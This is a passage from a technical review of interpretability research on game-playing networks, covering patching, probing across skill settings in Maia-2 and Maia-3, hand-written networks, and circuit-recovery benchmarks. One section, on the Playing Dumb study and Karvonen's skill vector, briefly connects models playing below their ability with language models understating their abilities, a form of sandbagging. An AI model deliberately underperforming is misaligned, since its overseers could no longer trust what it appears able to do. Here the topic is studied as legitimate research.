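Kshirsagar found the same order of severity before and after the model's reinforcement learning, but the losses were smaller afterwards. The model is a weak player that matches Stockfish's top move in about 10 per cent of positions, so a stronger model might use its thoughts differently. Yang, Chen and colleagues found a similar order in Switch, a language model for mathematics, but took it as evidence that the silent steps matter. But random vectors caused a loss of 9.5 percentage points in Switch,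 so the models themselves may differ.

Patching Leela with activations from a nearly identical board disrupts the network much less than inserting zeros, but it is still somewhat unnatural because the network has to process one square from one board together with 63 squares from another. Leela also normally receives the preceding positions, and no real game leads to the altered board. Jenner and colleagues avoided this history problem by training the network further until it played equally well without the preceding positions. Sandmann and colleagues kept the original history, then repeated the patching in two other ways and got the same overall pattern.

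### When an intervention does nothing

A lack of effect can also mislead. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions. In their best model, probes identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. It is easy to test whether the model uses this information, because it writes X's moves as numbers from 1 to 9 and O's moves as numbers from 10 to 18. Changing the model's representation of whose turn it is should therefore move its answer from one range to the other.

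Nagar and Tan added the direction that separates X's turns from O's turns to the activations at six layers and several strengths. The answer never moved to the other range. Random directions of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so the additions were reaching the later computation. The direction encodes whose turn it is, but changing the activations along it is not enough to change which player's move the model writes.

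The model may still take into account whose turn it is, because later layers may be able to recover this information from the prompt. Sandmann and colleagues found similar compensation in Leela, where the layer-13 head partly backs up the one in layer 12. A researcher who removes only one such component will underestimate how much the network depends on the information that component carries.

Nagar and Tan also looked for a place where changing the activations does change the move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differ in the location of one opposing piece and have different best moves. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gives its answer, patched in the activations from the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model then gave the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch. Patching in activations from an unrelated board produced that board's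 move in only 12 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference.

These results suggest that information about the board becomes decisive for the answer after layer 21. The earlier patches may have failed because they replaced the activations at only one place in the text, so later layers could still draw on the original board described in the rest of the prompt. Patches from unrelated boards also failed. If layer 25 held a finished move, that move should have transferred from any board, so the last layers probably still combine what layer 25 holds with other information from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show how they do this or how the model finds the best move.

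## Holding the position fixed while the skill setting changes

When researchers patch activations into Leela from an altered board, the two runs start from different positions. Maia-2 and Maia-3 take a player's rating as an input alongside the board, so researchers can change the rating and keep the position fixed. For example, they can run either network on the same board with ratings of 1100 and 1900 and see whether it predicts a different move.

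*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle in which one move gives mate. Although the move gives mate whatever the rating, Maia-2 assigns it a probability of 0.22 at a rating of 1100 and 0.45 at 1900, and ranks it first only from 1500 upwards.

The network's output depends on the rating e as well as the board x. If e changes while x and the weights stay the same, every position label keeps its value, so the labels can't explain a change in the move. That change must come from how the network processes the board. Comparing snapshots of AlphaZero from different stages of training doesn't support this conclusion, because their weights also differ.

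The comparison doesn't reveal what the rating changes inside the network. At a low rating, the network might fail to compute something that it computes at a high one, or it might compute the same things and use them differently. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) contains a small gate that shows how fixed weights can do the latter. Let v be a number between −1 and 1, such as a scaled king-safety score, and let b be an input that is either 0 or 1. The gate computes

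g(b, v) = ReLU(v − M(1 − b)) − ReLU(−v − M(1 − b)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and M is a constant above 1. Take M = 2 and v = 0.5. If b is 1, the result is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the score passes through. If b is 0, both terms are zero and so is the result. If b stood for a high rating, a probe could read king safety before the gate at every rating, but the later layers would receive it only at high ones.

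### The same 172 labels at eleven ratings

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues tested which of the two explanations fits Maia-2. They were interested partly because a language model imitating a novice may give answers that understate its abilities, though they don't claim that language models work like Maia-2.

Maia-2 has eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected 2.28 million Lichess positions in which the predicted move switches once as the rating rises, from a worse move to an engine's best move. They kept the 1.15 million positions in which the move predicted at the lowest setting is a blunder, meaning it lowers the player's winning chance by more than ten percentage points. Positions where the move switches are a minority, since Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating alters Maia-2's move at most 22 per cent of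 the time, and changing the opponent's rating at most 6 per cent.

A program computes each of the 172 labels from the board without search. Of these, 128 indicate whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and king danger, which is true if the opponent attacks at least five squares next to the king. In 93.6 per cent of the positions, at least one label marks something that the high-rating move deals with and the low-rating move does not.

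Rating information enters Maia-2 in two transformer blocks near the end of the network. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of label and rating after each block. Average accuracy was 96.0 per cent after the first block and 95.9 per cent after the second, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy on each label varied little between ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest, so the network stores the labels in much the same directions across ratings.

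Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2's blunders at low ratings are not caused by a loss of these concepts. By contrast, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many concepts become easier to read in networks trained to imitate stronger players. If these are separate networks, like the first Maia models, they may have learned different things from different players' games, whereas Maia-2 uses the same weights for all ratings.

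### Board features that the rating never touches

Maia-2's design could by itself explain why probe accuracy stays so level. Before the two transformer blocks, twelve convolutional blocks process the board with no access to the rating. Their result, z₀(x), is therefore identical at every setting. Each transformer block then adds something to its input instead of replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activations that the probes read are

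z(x, e) = z₀(x) + Δ(x, e),

where only Δ depends on the rating. If a probe can read "the queen can be captured" from z₀, it will probably also be able to read it from z at every rating, unless Δ happens to cover it up. The label would then survive at low ratings because the rating has no way to reach it.

Jiao and colleagues do not report a probe on z₀. If one also reached about 96 per cent, we would learn little from their result about how Maia-2 imitates weak players. A probe on Δ alone would be more informative.

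Tang and colleagues had already probed Maia-2 for a few concepts, both before and after the point where the rating enters. Before that point the scores were flat, because the network had not yet received the rating. Afterwards, scores for Stockfish's overall evaluation rose with the rating, while those for the bishop pair and for capturing the queen stayed flat. The 172 labels include the bishop pair and capturing the queen, but not the overall evaluation. Jiao and colleagues chose labels that depend only on the current board and need no judgement, which makes them exact but probably also the least likely to vary with skill. They acknowledge that planning several moves ahead might give a different result.

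Maia-2's value head predicts the results of games between players of the given strength, and weak players often fail to win from winning positions. At a low rating, the network may therefore accurately encode a different quantity from Stockfish's evaluation, so even the varying score for that evaluation doesn't prove that the network has less chess knowledge at low ratings.

The form of the data could also hide differences between skill settings. Maia-2 carries the board through its transformer blocks as eight lists of 1,024 numbers, and the probes read only the average of the eight. This matters little after the second block, because the output layer also receives an average. After the first block, however, information could move between lists in a way that changes what the second block does with it but leaves the average unchanged. Because the labels are only yes or no, a network that counted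 the attacked squares around the king exactly at high ratings and roughly at low ones might also get the same score for king danger at both.

### Recovering the best move at low ratings

If Maia-2 keeps the concepts at low ratings, it should be possible to get better moves from the same activations. Jiao and colleagues tried this by retraining the output layer, which scores every move as Wz + b, where z is the final list of 1,024 activations. They froze the rest of the network and trained a new W and b for each of 71 labels, with the best move as the target at every rating.

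They also trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the second block and multiplied the features that best matched a label by a factor of 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table gives the percentage of test positions in which the network chose the best move.

| Rating | Unchanged network | Random features | Matching features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
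| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band, so most of the gain doesn't depend on training it on low-rating activations.

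The retrained layer is in effect a probe whose label is the best move. Its success shows that the low-rating activations encode enough for a linear formula to find that move, but Maia-2 never performed the computation in that formula. The original output layer doesn't receive the rating and is the same at every setting. It can produce different moves only if it receives different activations, so the rating must change something earlier in the network. The 172 probes barely detect this change. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the moves by retraining the output layer doesn't show that the original mechanism is there.

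The way they chose positions may also have made recovery easier. For example, a position qualified for the label "poorly defended enemy piece on e5" only if the best move dealt with that piece, typically by capturing it, and the move at the lowest rating did not. An output layer could then do well by raising the score of every move that ends on e5, since few legal moves do. Jiao and colleagues found that layers trained for one label usually did worse than the unchanged network on positions chosen for other labels. They take this as evidence that each layer draws on its own concept instead of playing better in general, but a layer that only favoured captures on e5 would fail in the same way. Training the constants b while leaving W unchanged would show how much such a preference can achieve.

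The steering result is smaller, but it comes closer to testing whether the network uses the information, because the original output layer still chooses the move. Multiplying a feature has no effect if its activation is zero, so the gain to 42.7 per cent comes from features that were already active at the low rating. This supports the view that Maia-2 keeps the information but gives it too little weight. The random control is weaker than it looks, because most of the 16,384 features are probably inactive on any one board, and multiplying those does nothing. Choosing the random features from the active ones would be fairer.

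An earlier experiment also suggests that a chess language model can play below its ability. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen added a "skill vector" to the model's activations, computed from the difference between high-skill and low-skill games. In games from randomised starting positions, this raised the model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level by up to 2.6 times. From the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only slightly, while subtracting it made the model play considerably worse.

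### Removing every attention head at nineteen ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked where in Maia-3 the rating makes a difference. Maia-3 has no part that is shielded from the rating. Monroe and colleagues represent a rating k by 128 numbers,

eₖ = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000,

and attach them to the input for each of the 64 squares. A rating of 700 is 86 per cent "weak", and one of 2500 is an equal mixture.

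Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads. The test positions came from human games and contained forks that attack the king and queen at once, with 500 positions for each forking piece. At every rating from 700 to 2500, in steps of 100, Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the raw score of the forking move changed. The size of that change is the head's causal mass m, and the centre of mass is the average layer weighted by it:

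centre = Σ (layer × m) / Σ m.

Suppose a head in layer 2 has a mass of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has a mass of 0.4. The centre is (1.2 + 2.0)/1.0 = 3.2. If the deeper head's mass triples to 1.2, the centre moves to 7.2/1.8 = 4.0, even though the shallower head's mass is unchanged.

Litman reports the main results for positions in which the fork is Maia-3's first choice at all nineteen ratings.

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift of the centre from 700 to 2500, in layers |
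|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 ± 0.04 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |

The centre moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for every piece. Position labels could not have revealed this because the board doesn't change, nor could comparing moves, because Maia-3's top move stays the same throughout. More than half of the knight's shift happens between 700 and 1100, although each 100-point step changes the input by the same amount.

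Most of the shift comes from the effects of deeper heads growing with rating while the effect of a shallow head stays about the same, as in the worked example. Removing one head in layer 2 lowers the score of a fork by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating. For knight forks, the effect of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grows by a factor of four to eight, and at a rating of 2500 they account for 30 per cent of the total causal mass.

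The centre also moves deeper for moves that lose probability as the rating rises, so Maia-3's growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift. The shift is 0.32 layers for knight blunders and 0.29 for the best alternative to a knight fork. Some of the effect is therefore common to all moves, but it is much larger for knight forks. Litman also altered the boards so that the same knight move no longer forked both pieces, for example by moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square. The shift fell from 0.86 layers to 0.40 when the move only gave check, and to 0.34 when it only attacked the queen.

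Litman compares the result with research finding that human experts plan further ahead than novices. The puzzle data give little support for a link between deeper layers and longer plans. The solution shifted more than the best other move in the same position, by 0.15 layers in mates in one, 0.10 in mates in two and 0.12 in mates in three, but the differences between these three figures are within the margin of error.

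Litman removed only attention heads, so the shift can't be assumed to hold for the MLPs. Removing one head at a time also misses cases in which another head takes over, as happens in Leela. A deep head might seem more important at high ratings because other heads compensate less when it is gone. A second measure, which involves no removal, makes it less likely that the shift is an artefact. Litman used the logit lens to read the fork's score at each layer and found that the score reaches 75 per cent of its final value in later layers as the rating rises.

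### A fork detector that was something else

Exact labels allowed averaging over hundreds of forks, but choosing positions by label can also lead researchers to misname a component. Litman had run into this problem a few months earlier with the smallest Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), removing one head in layer 5 lowered the score of a knight fork by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14. Without the head, the fork was no longer the top-scoring move in 62 of 100 positions.

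The head looked like a fork detector because every test position contained a knight fork. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman tested other moves. Removing the head changed the score of pawn forks by only 0.10. Removing it also raised the scores of bad knight moves, by 0.78 for those that attack nothing and 0.27 for those that make a threat, and lowered the scores of good knight moves. Litman now describes the head as an "auditor" of knight moves that mostly suppresses pointless ones.

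Part of this pattern may arise because Litman defined good moves as Maia-3's own first choices and bad moves as ones with a low probability. A move with a high total score tends to have positive contributions from many heads, so removing almost any one of them will tend to lower that score. This can't explain why the head suppresses quiet bad moves so much more than threatening ones, but it is a reason to treat the new name with some caution too.

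### How far the two studies agree

Jiao and colleagues and Litman both found that the rating changes how a fixed network processes a fixed board. As the rating changes, the accuracy of the probes stays constant in Maia-2, and the contribution of the head in layer 2 stays constant in Maia-3. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a related chess network that takes text prompts. On 256 examples, its last encoder layer and policy head made much larger updates than its earlier layers. This resembles Litman's result, although the size of an update is not the same as its effect on the move.

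The two studies don't confirm each other's explanations. Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which the move changes with the rating, while Litman's main results come from positions in which it stays the same. Litman also did not measure whether Maia-3 encodes forks equally well at every rating. The head in layer 5 might contribute little at 700 because it doesn't compute where a knight could fork, or because later layers give its output little weight. Removing the head has a small effect in either case, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. The first possibility would mean that Maia-3 has less information at low ratings, contrary to what Jiao and colleagues concluded about Maia-2.

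Running the 172 labels on Maia-3 would help decide between them. The rating is present from the first layer in Maia-3, so if probe accuracy stayed the same across skill settings, that would not follow from the design, whereas in Maia-2 it may. A probe trained on the output of the layer-5 head alone to find the squares from which a knight could fork would show whether that output already contains this information at the 700 setting.

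## Networks whose computation is known because it was written by hand

Maia-3's weights came from training, so nobody can look up which of the two explanations for Litman's layer-5 head is right. But when someone writes a network's weights by hand from an explicit algorithm, both kinds of ground truth are available. A tablebase gives the correct result for each position, and the algorithm shows how the network arrived at its move.

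Garrido Merchán tested how well language models can write such networks. Claude Sonnet 5, which could run code and test its work, wrote the main set of ten networks for games from Nim to chess endgames. No network learned from examples of play.

### From rules to weights

The units in these networks add up weighted inputs and replace negative results with zero. If each of k inputs is either 0 or 1, the unit

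ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

gives 1 when all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and".

For the rook endgame, the input is a list of 192 zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the three pieces on each of the 64 squares. In the position at the start of this report, the three ones stand for a White king on f6, a rook on g1 and a Black king on h8. An "and" unit connected to these three inputs gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the rook is on e1 instead, only two of these inputs are 1 and the unit gives 2 − 2 = 0.

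An exact-match unit recognises a single stored position. If s is the stored position, written as n zeros and ones of which n₀ are zeros, the unit is

ReLU(x · (2s − 1) + n₀ − (n − 1)).

The product x · (2s − 1) adds 1 for each piece on its square in the stored position and subtracts 1 for each piece on any other square. In the example, n is 192 and n₀ is 189. If the board matches the stored position, the product is 3 and the unit outputs 3 + 189 − 191 = 1. With the rook on e1, the product is 2 − 1 = 1, so the total is 1 + 189 − 191 = −1 and the unit outputs 0.

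The network chooses a move by scoring every candidate. Each condition that a move satisfies adds a weight, and each weight is at least a hundred times the size of the next one down. Suppose that giving mate adds 10,000, a safe rook move that tightens the space around the Black king adds 100, bringing the White king closer adds 1, and an illegal move loses 1,000,000. With the White king on f7, the rook on g1 and the Black king on h7, rook to h1 gives mate and scores at least 10,000. No other legal move can score more than 101, so the network plays rook to h1.

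Two plies earlier, White needs to play king to f7. No move gives mate in that position, so the choice depends on the lower tiers, and none of them represents "this allows mate next move".

### Good single moves, lost games

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one network for king and rook against king and another for king and queen against king. Garrido Merchán checked both on every legal position with White to move. Each network then played 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

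| | Rook endgame | Queen endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Chosen move is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Gives mate when mate in one is possible | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chosen move reduces the distance to mate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Full games won | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of the games and failed to mate within forty moves in another 40.9 per cent. The queen network never lost its queen but usually ran out of moves. Raising the rook network's weight for giving check helped it find more single-move tactics but made its games longer, because most checks don't bring mate closer.

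The networks' results for mate in one differ because of a known difference in their weights. The queen network contains a circuit that computes the Black king's replies to each candidate move, so its test for mate is exact. The rook network has no such circuit, and its mating moves come from cruder conditions that often happen to select a mate. It still finds 1,284 of the 1,512 mates. A researcher who saw only these moves might well wrongly conclude that the network checks whether the Black king can escape and occasionally makes an error.

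Garrido Merchán attributes the lost games to the lack of search. The evidence includes a network for standard Connect Four that beat a random player in over 99 per cent of games but lost all 800 games to a simple program searching four plies ahead. Leela, however, seems to look several moves ahead in a single run, so these losses don't show that a network can't plan in one run. Another attempt at the rook endgame shows that a network of this kind can play it perfectly.

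In that attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote two versions. One follows rules and can force mate against every defence from 8.66 per cent of the positions. The other reads out distances to mate from a tablebase stored inside it, so it agrees perfectly with the tablebase and wins from all the positions in at most sixteen moves. Garrido Merchán concludes that the difficulty lies in finding a compact rule, not in what the network can represent.

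The rule-based version's playing score also depends heavily on the opponent. It won 61.79 per cent of its games against one particular defender, about seven times the share of positions from which it can force mate against every defence.

A known algorithm can still be wrong. In a further attempt, a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a rook network and a program to check it. Because they had the same author, both wrongly treated the Black king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. An exhaustive test of White's moves missed the mistake, and the model found it only when it played out full games. The outside checks described earlier make such a mistake less likely in Garrido Merchán's rook table.

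### Equal values from different rules

On smaller boards, a network can combine rules with a table of exceptions. Wherever the rules would pick a wrong move, an exact-match unit adds a large bonus to a right one. The smallest table that works therefore has exactly one entry for each position in which the rules fail. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 wrote networks for the same three games:

| Game | Positions to decide | Exceptions, Sonnet | Exceptions, Opus | Parameters, Sonnet | Parameters, Opus |
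|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 | 4,095 | 556 | 367 | 16,924 | 10,655 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | 2,474 | 139,361 | 128,590 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 | 104,399 | 751 | 751 | 62,363 | 57,995 |

All six networks achieve the exact game value from every position, so labelling positions with that value doesn't distinguish the two networks for a game. Their rules differ, and so do the sizes of most of their tables. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing edges, and a player who completes a box scores it and moves again. The rule "complete a box whenever you can" sometimes fails because leaving a box can win a longer chain later. This is the main reason Sonnet's Dots and Boxes network needs exceptions for 13.6 per cent of positions, compared with 1.8 per cent for its tic-tac-toe network.

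Two exact networks may choose different moves in many positions, because several moves may keep the same value, as 19 of the 21 do in the rook example. Comparing their moves is therefore a stricter test than comparing values, but it wouldn't separate two networks that break ties the same way. Deleting the tables would separate them, since one Dots and Boxes network would then go wrong in 556 positions and the other in 367.

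Some games need no table at all. In Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters, the network computes the nim-sum from units such as

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1),

which gives 2 − 2 = 0 when both bits are 1 and 1 − 0 = 1 when only one is. Wythoff's game is a relative of Nim with two heaps, in which a player may also take the same number from both. It has a formula too, but the formula uses the golden ratio, which is irrational, and no fixed circuit of this kind computes it for heaps of every size. The network for Wythoff's game stores 57 entries for a game with only 64 positions. Both networks play perfectly, one by calculating and the other almost entirely by looking up answers.

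### What a probe would find in a table

Probes may not expose a network that only looks up its answers. The following argument for this is theoretical and concerns an idealised network.

A rook-endgame network could have a single hidden layer with one exact-match unit for each of the 175,168 positions. In every position, exactly one unit is 1 and the rest are 0, and the output layer gives the move stored for that unit. If a researcher trains a linear probe w·z + b on this layer to predict how many files the rook leaves to the Black king, the probe's output in position i is wᵢ + b.

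Training can set each wᵢ separately, so the probe can fit any labels on the positions it has seen, even random numbers. If three training positions have the labels 1, 3 and 2 and b is 2, the weights −1, 1 and 0 fit them exactly. A new position activates a unit whose weight no training example has influenced. The usual penalty on weights keeps that weight at zero, so the probe outputs 2 whatever the correct label is. On many new positions, r² would be about zero, and accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label would be about 50 per cent. A test on held-out positions therefore detects this kind of lookup, even though the hidden layer determines the label.

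The same test can miss a slightly different table. Suppose a layer has one unit for each placement of the rook and the Black king, wherever the White king stands, and later layers bring in the White king. There are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 such placements, so each covers at least 43 positions on average. If the researcher splits the positions at random, almost every placement in the test set will also appear in the training set with the White king on another square. The number of free files depends only on the rook and the Black king, so the probe will get nearly all the test positions right by memorising an answer for each placement, even though no unit counts files. The researcher would have to keep whole placements out of the training set to reveal this.

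A held-out test also can't show whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose the table network carried its 192 inputs alongside the hidden units. A linear probe could then read the rook's file in every new position, because the file is a weighted sum of the rook's 64 inputs, but the network would still get its move from the table alone.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers have built larger collections of networks with known computations, mostly for tasks outside games. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each point in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP marks every "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each point. Each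 quantity has its own known place in the activations, so anyone can check whether a probe finds it there.

Lindner and colleagues also showed that training can easily make such knowledge inexact. They took a compiled network that sorts numbers, froze its weights, and trained only a matrix that compressed its activations into fewer dimensions. The training penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network stored each number's target position as a set of on/off units, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single quantity. The original program was therefore no longer an exact description of the compressed network.

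*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 of these programs with their transformers. The best language model they tried wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, so they wrote many by hand. Language models have improved a great deal since. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformer weights directly for 13 tasks, such as multiplication and sorting. Every run was fully accurate on 2,000 new examples.

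Mehta and colleagues also tested whether they could explain these networks. One session of the model described a network in at most 200 words, and another session rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt networks for these tasks were fully accurate, but that doesn't show that the description conveyed the algorithm, since a capable model might solve the task in its own way. Size is better evidence, because the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without a description had 2,043 times as many.

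Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and look quite unlike trained ones. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out known programs. During training, they transplanted intermediate results (interchange interventions) and rewarded the transformer for responding as the program would. Parts outside the planned circuit could still affect the output, so they also penalized any change in the output when they intervened on those parts. The collection contains 86 transformers, 85 of them based on compiled programs.

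### How well methods recover a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these transformers to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them one at a time, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, had not found a significant difference between the two.

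*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun on 16 transformers of this type, which shows that a method can score well and still make many mistakes. One common score, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. ACDC's median AUROC was 0.979. But when Tan and colleagues allowed it no more connections than the true circuit has, it typically found only 56 per cent of the true ones, and the best of the other methods found 59 per cent.

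The two figures are compatible because true connections are rare, typically about 6 per cent of the total. If 17 of 300 connections are true, 2 per cent of the false ones is still about six connections, enough to push many true ones out of the top 17.

When applied to connections, subnetwork probing found 47 per cent of the true connections under the same limit. Yet across a range of circuit sizes, its circuits preserved the network's behaviour almost as well as ACDC's did. Tan and colleagues point out that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the known connections. In a network written by hand, a researcher can count how many of them the circuit misses.

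Even in these transformers, the known circuit may not fully describe the computation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages, the output stayed the same, but it often changed when they set those activations to zero. The training penalty allows parts outside the circuit to contribute a constant, so zeroing them probably removes something the circuit relies on, much as in Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

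After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents the true circuits of 84 of these transformers and let them run experiments. The best agent described the overall task correctly in 83 per cent of cases, but its descriptions of individual components averaged only 0.59 out of 1. The component scores are the better measure of whether the agents explained the computation, because the agents also saw example inputs and outputs and could have guessed many of the tasks from these without understanding the circuit.

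### Are these networks too unlike trained ones?

Methods may behave differently on networks that nobody designed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes the tasks in InterpBench as relatively simple because people designed the circuits. Each transformer in that collection does one small job, whereas Leela must handle every kind of chess position. Lindner and colleagues themselves call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar".

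Gupta and colleagues can answer part of the objection. The weights of their transformers are distributed much like those of ordinary trained ones, and ACDC behaves more similarly on their transformers and ordinary ones than on compiled and ordinary ones. But similarly distributed weights don't guarantee similar computations. In Leela, a head in layer 13 partly backs up one in layer 12. The penalty Gupta and colleagues used discourages such backups outside the planned circuit, so their transformers are a poor test of whether a method would detect one.

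A method that fails on a compiled transformer may still work on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might depend on properties that only trained networks have, although Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that anything able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. InterpBench may contain an example of such a method, one that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients and did badly on the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their transformers were unusually small, possibly because the team had trained the transformers until they made no mistakes, so the failure might be due more to the benchmark than to the method.

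The network with the stored distances shows that perfect play in the rook endgame doesn't require tracking the Black king's confinement, even if training would be unlikely to produce such a network. But a success rate such as ACDC's 56 per cent applies only to networks like the ones tested, and nobody knows how close the rate for Leela would be to that figure.

A trained chess network containing a known, deliberately planted computation would give a better estimate, but nobody seems to have published one. Sandmann and colleagues review work on concepts, look-ahead and world models in trained chess networks, all of it aimed at discovering what training produced. Work on Othello comes closer to providing a test. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to describe when individual neurons become active, and found some that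 detect when a diagonal move becomes legal. They offer the resulting map of neurons to researchers who want to test other methods. But they discovered these rules in a trained network rather than planting them, so the map could be wrong.

The training method behind InterpBench could probably be adapted to chess. Researchers could train a transformer on the rook endgame and require it to store the number of files left to the Black king in units they choose. If they altered that number, the network would have to change its move as a handwritten algorithm would. Colleagues who don't know which units were chosen could then study the network with probes, autoencoders and patching, and the researchers could mark their results right or wrong. Most of Gupta and colleagues' transformers took between one and eight hours each to train on a single graphics card, but a network that plays a whole endgame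 would take longer.
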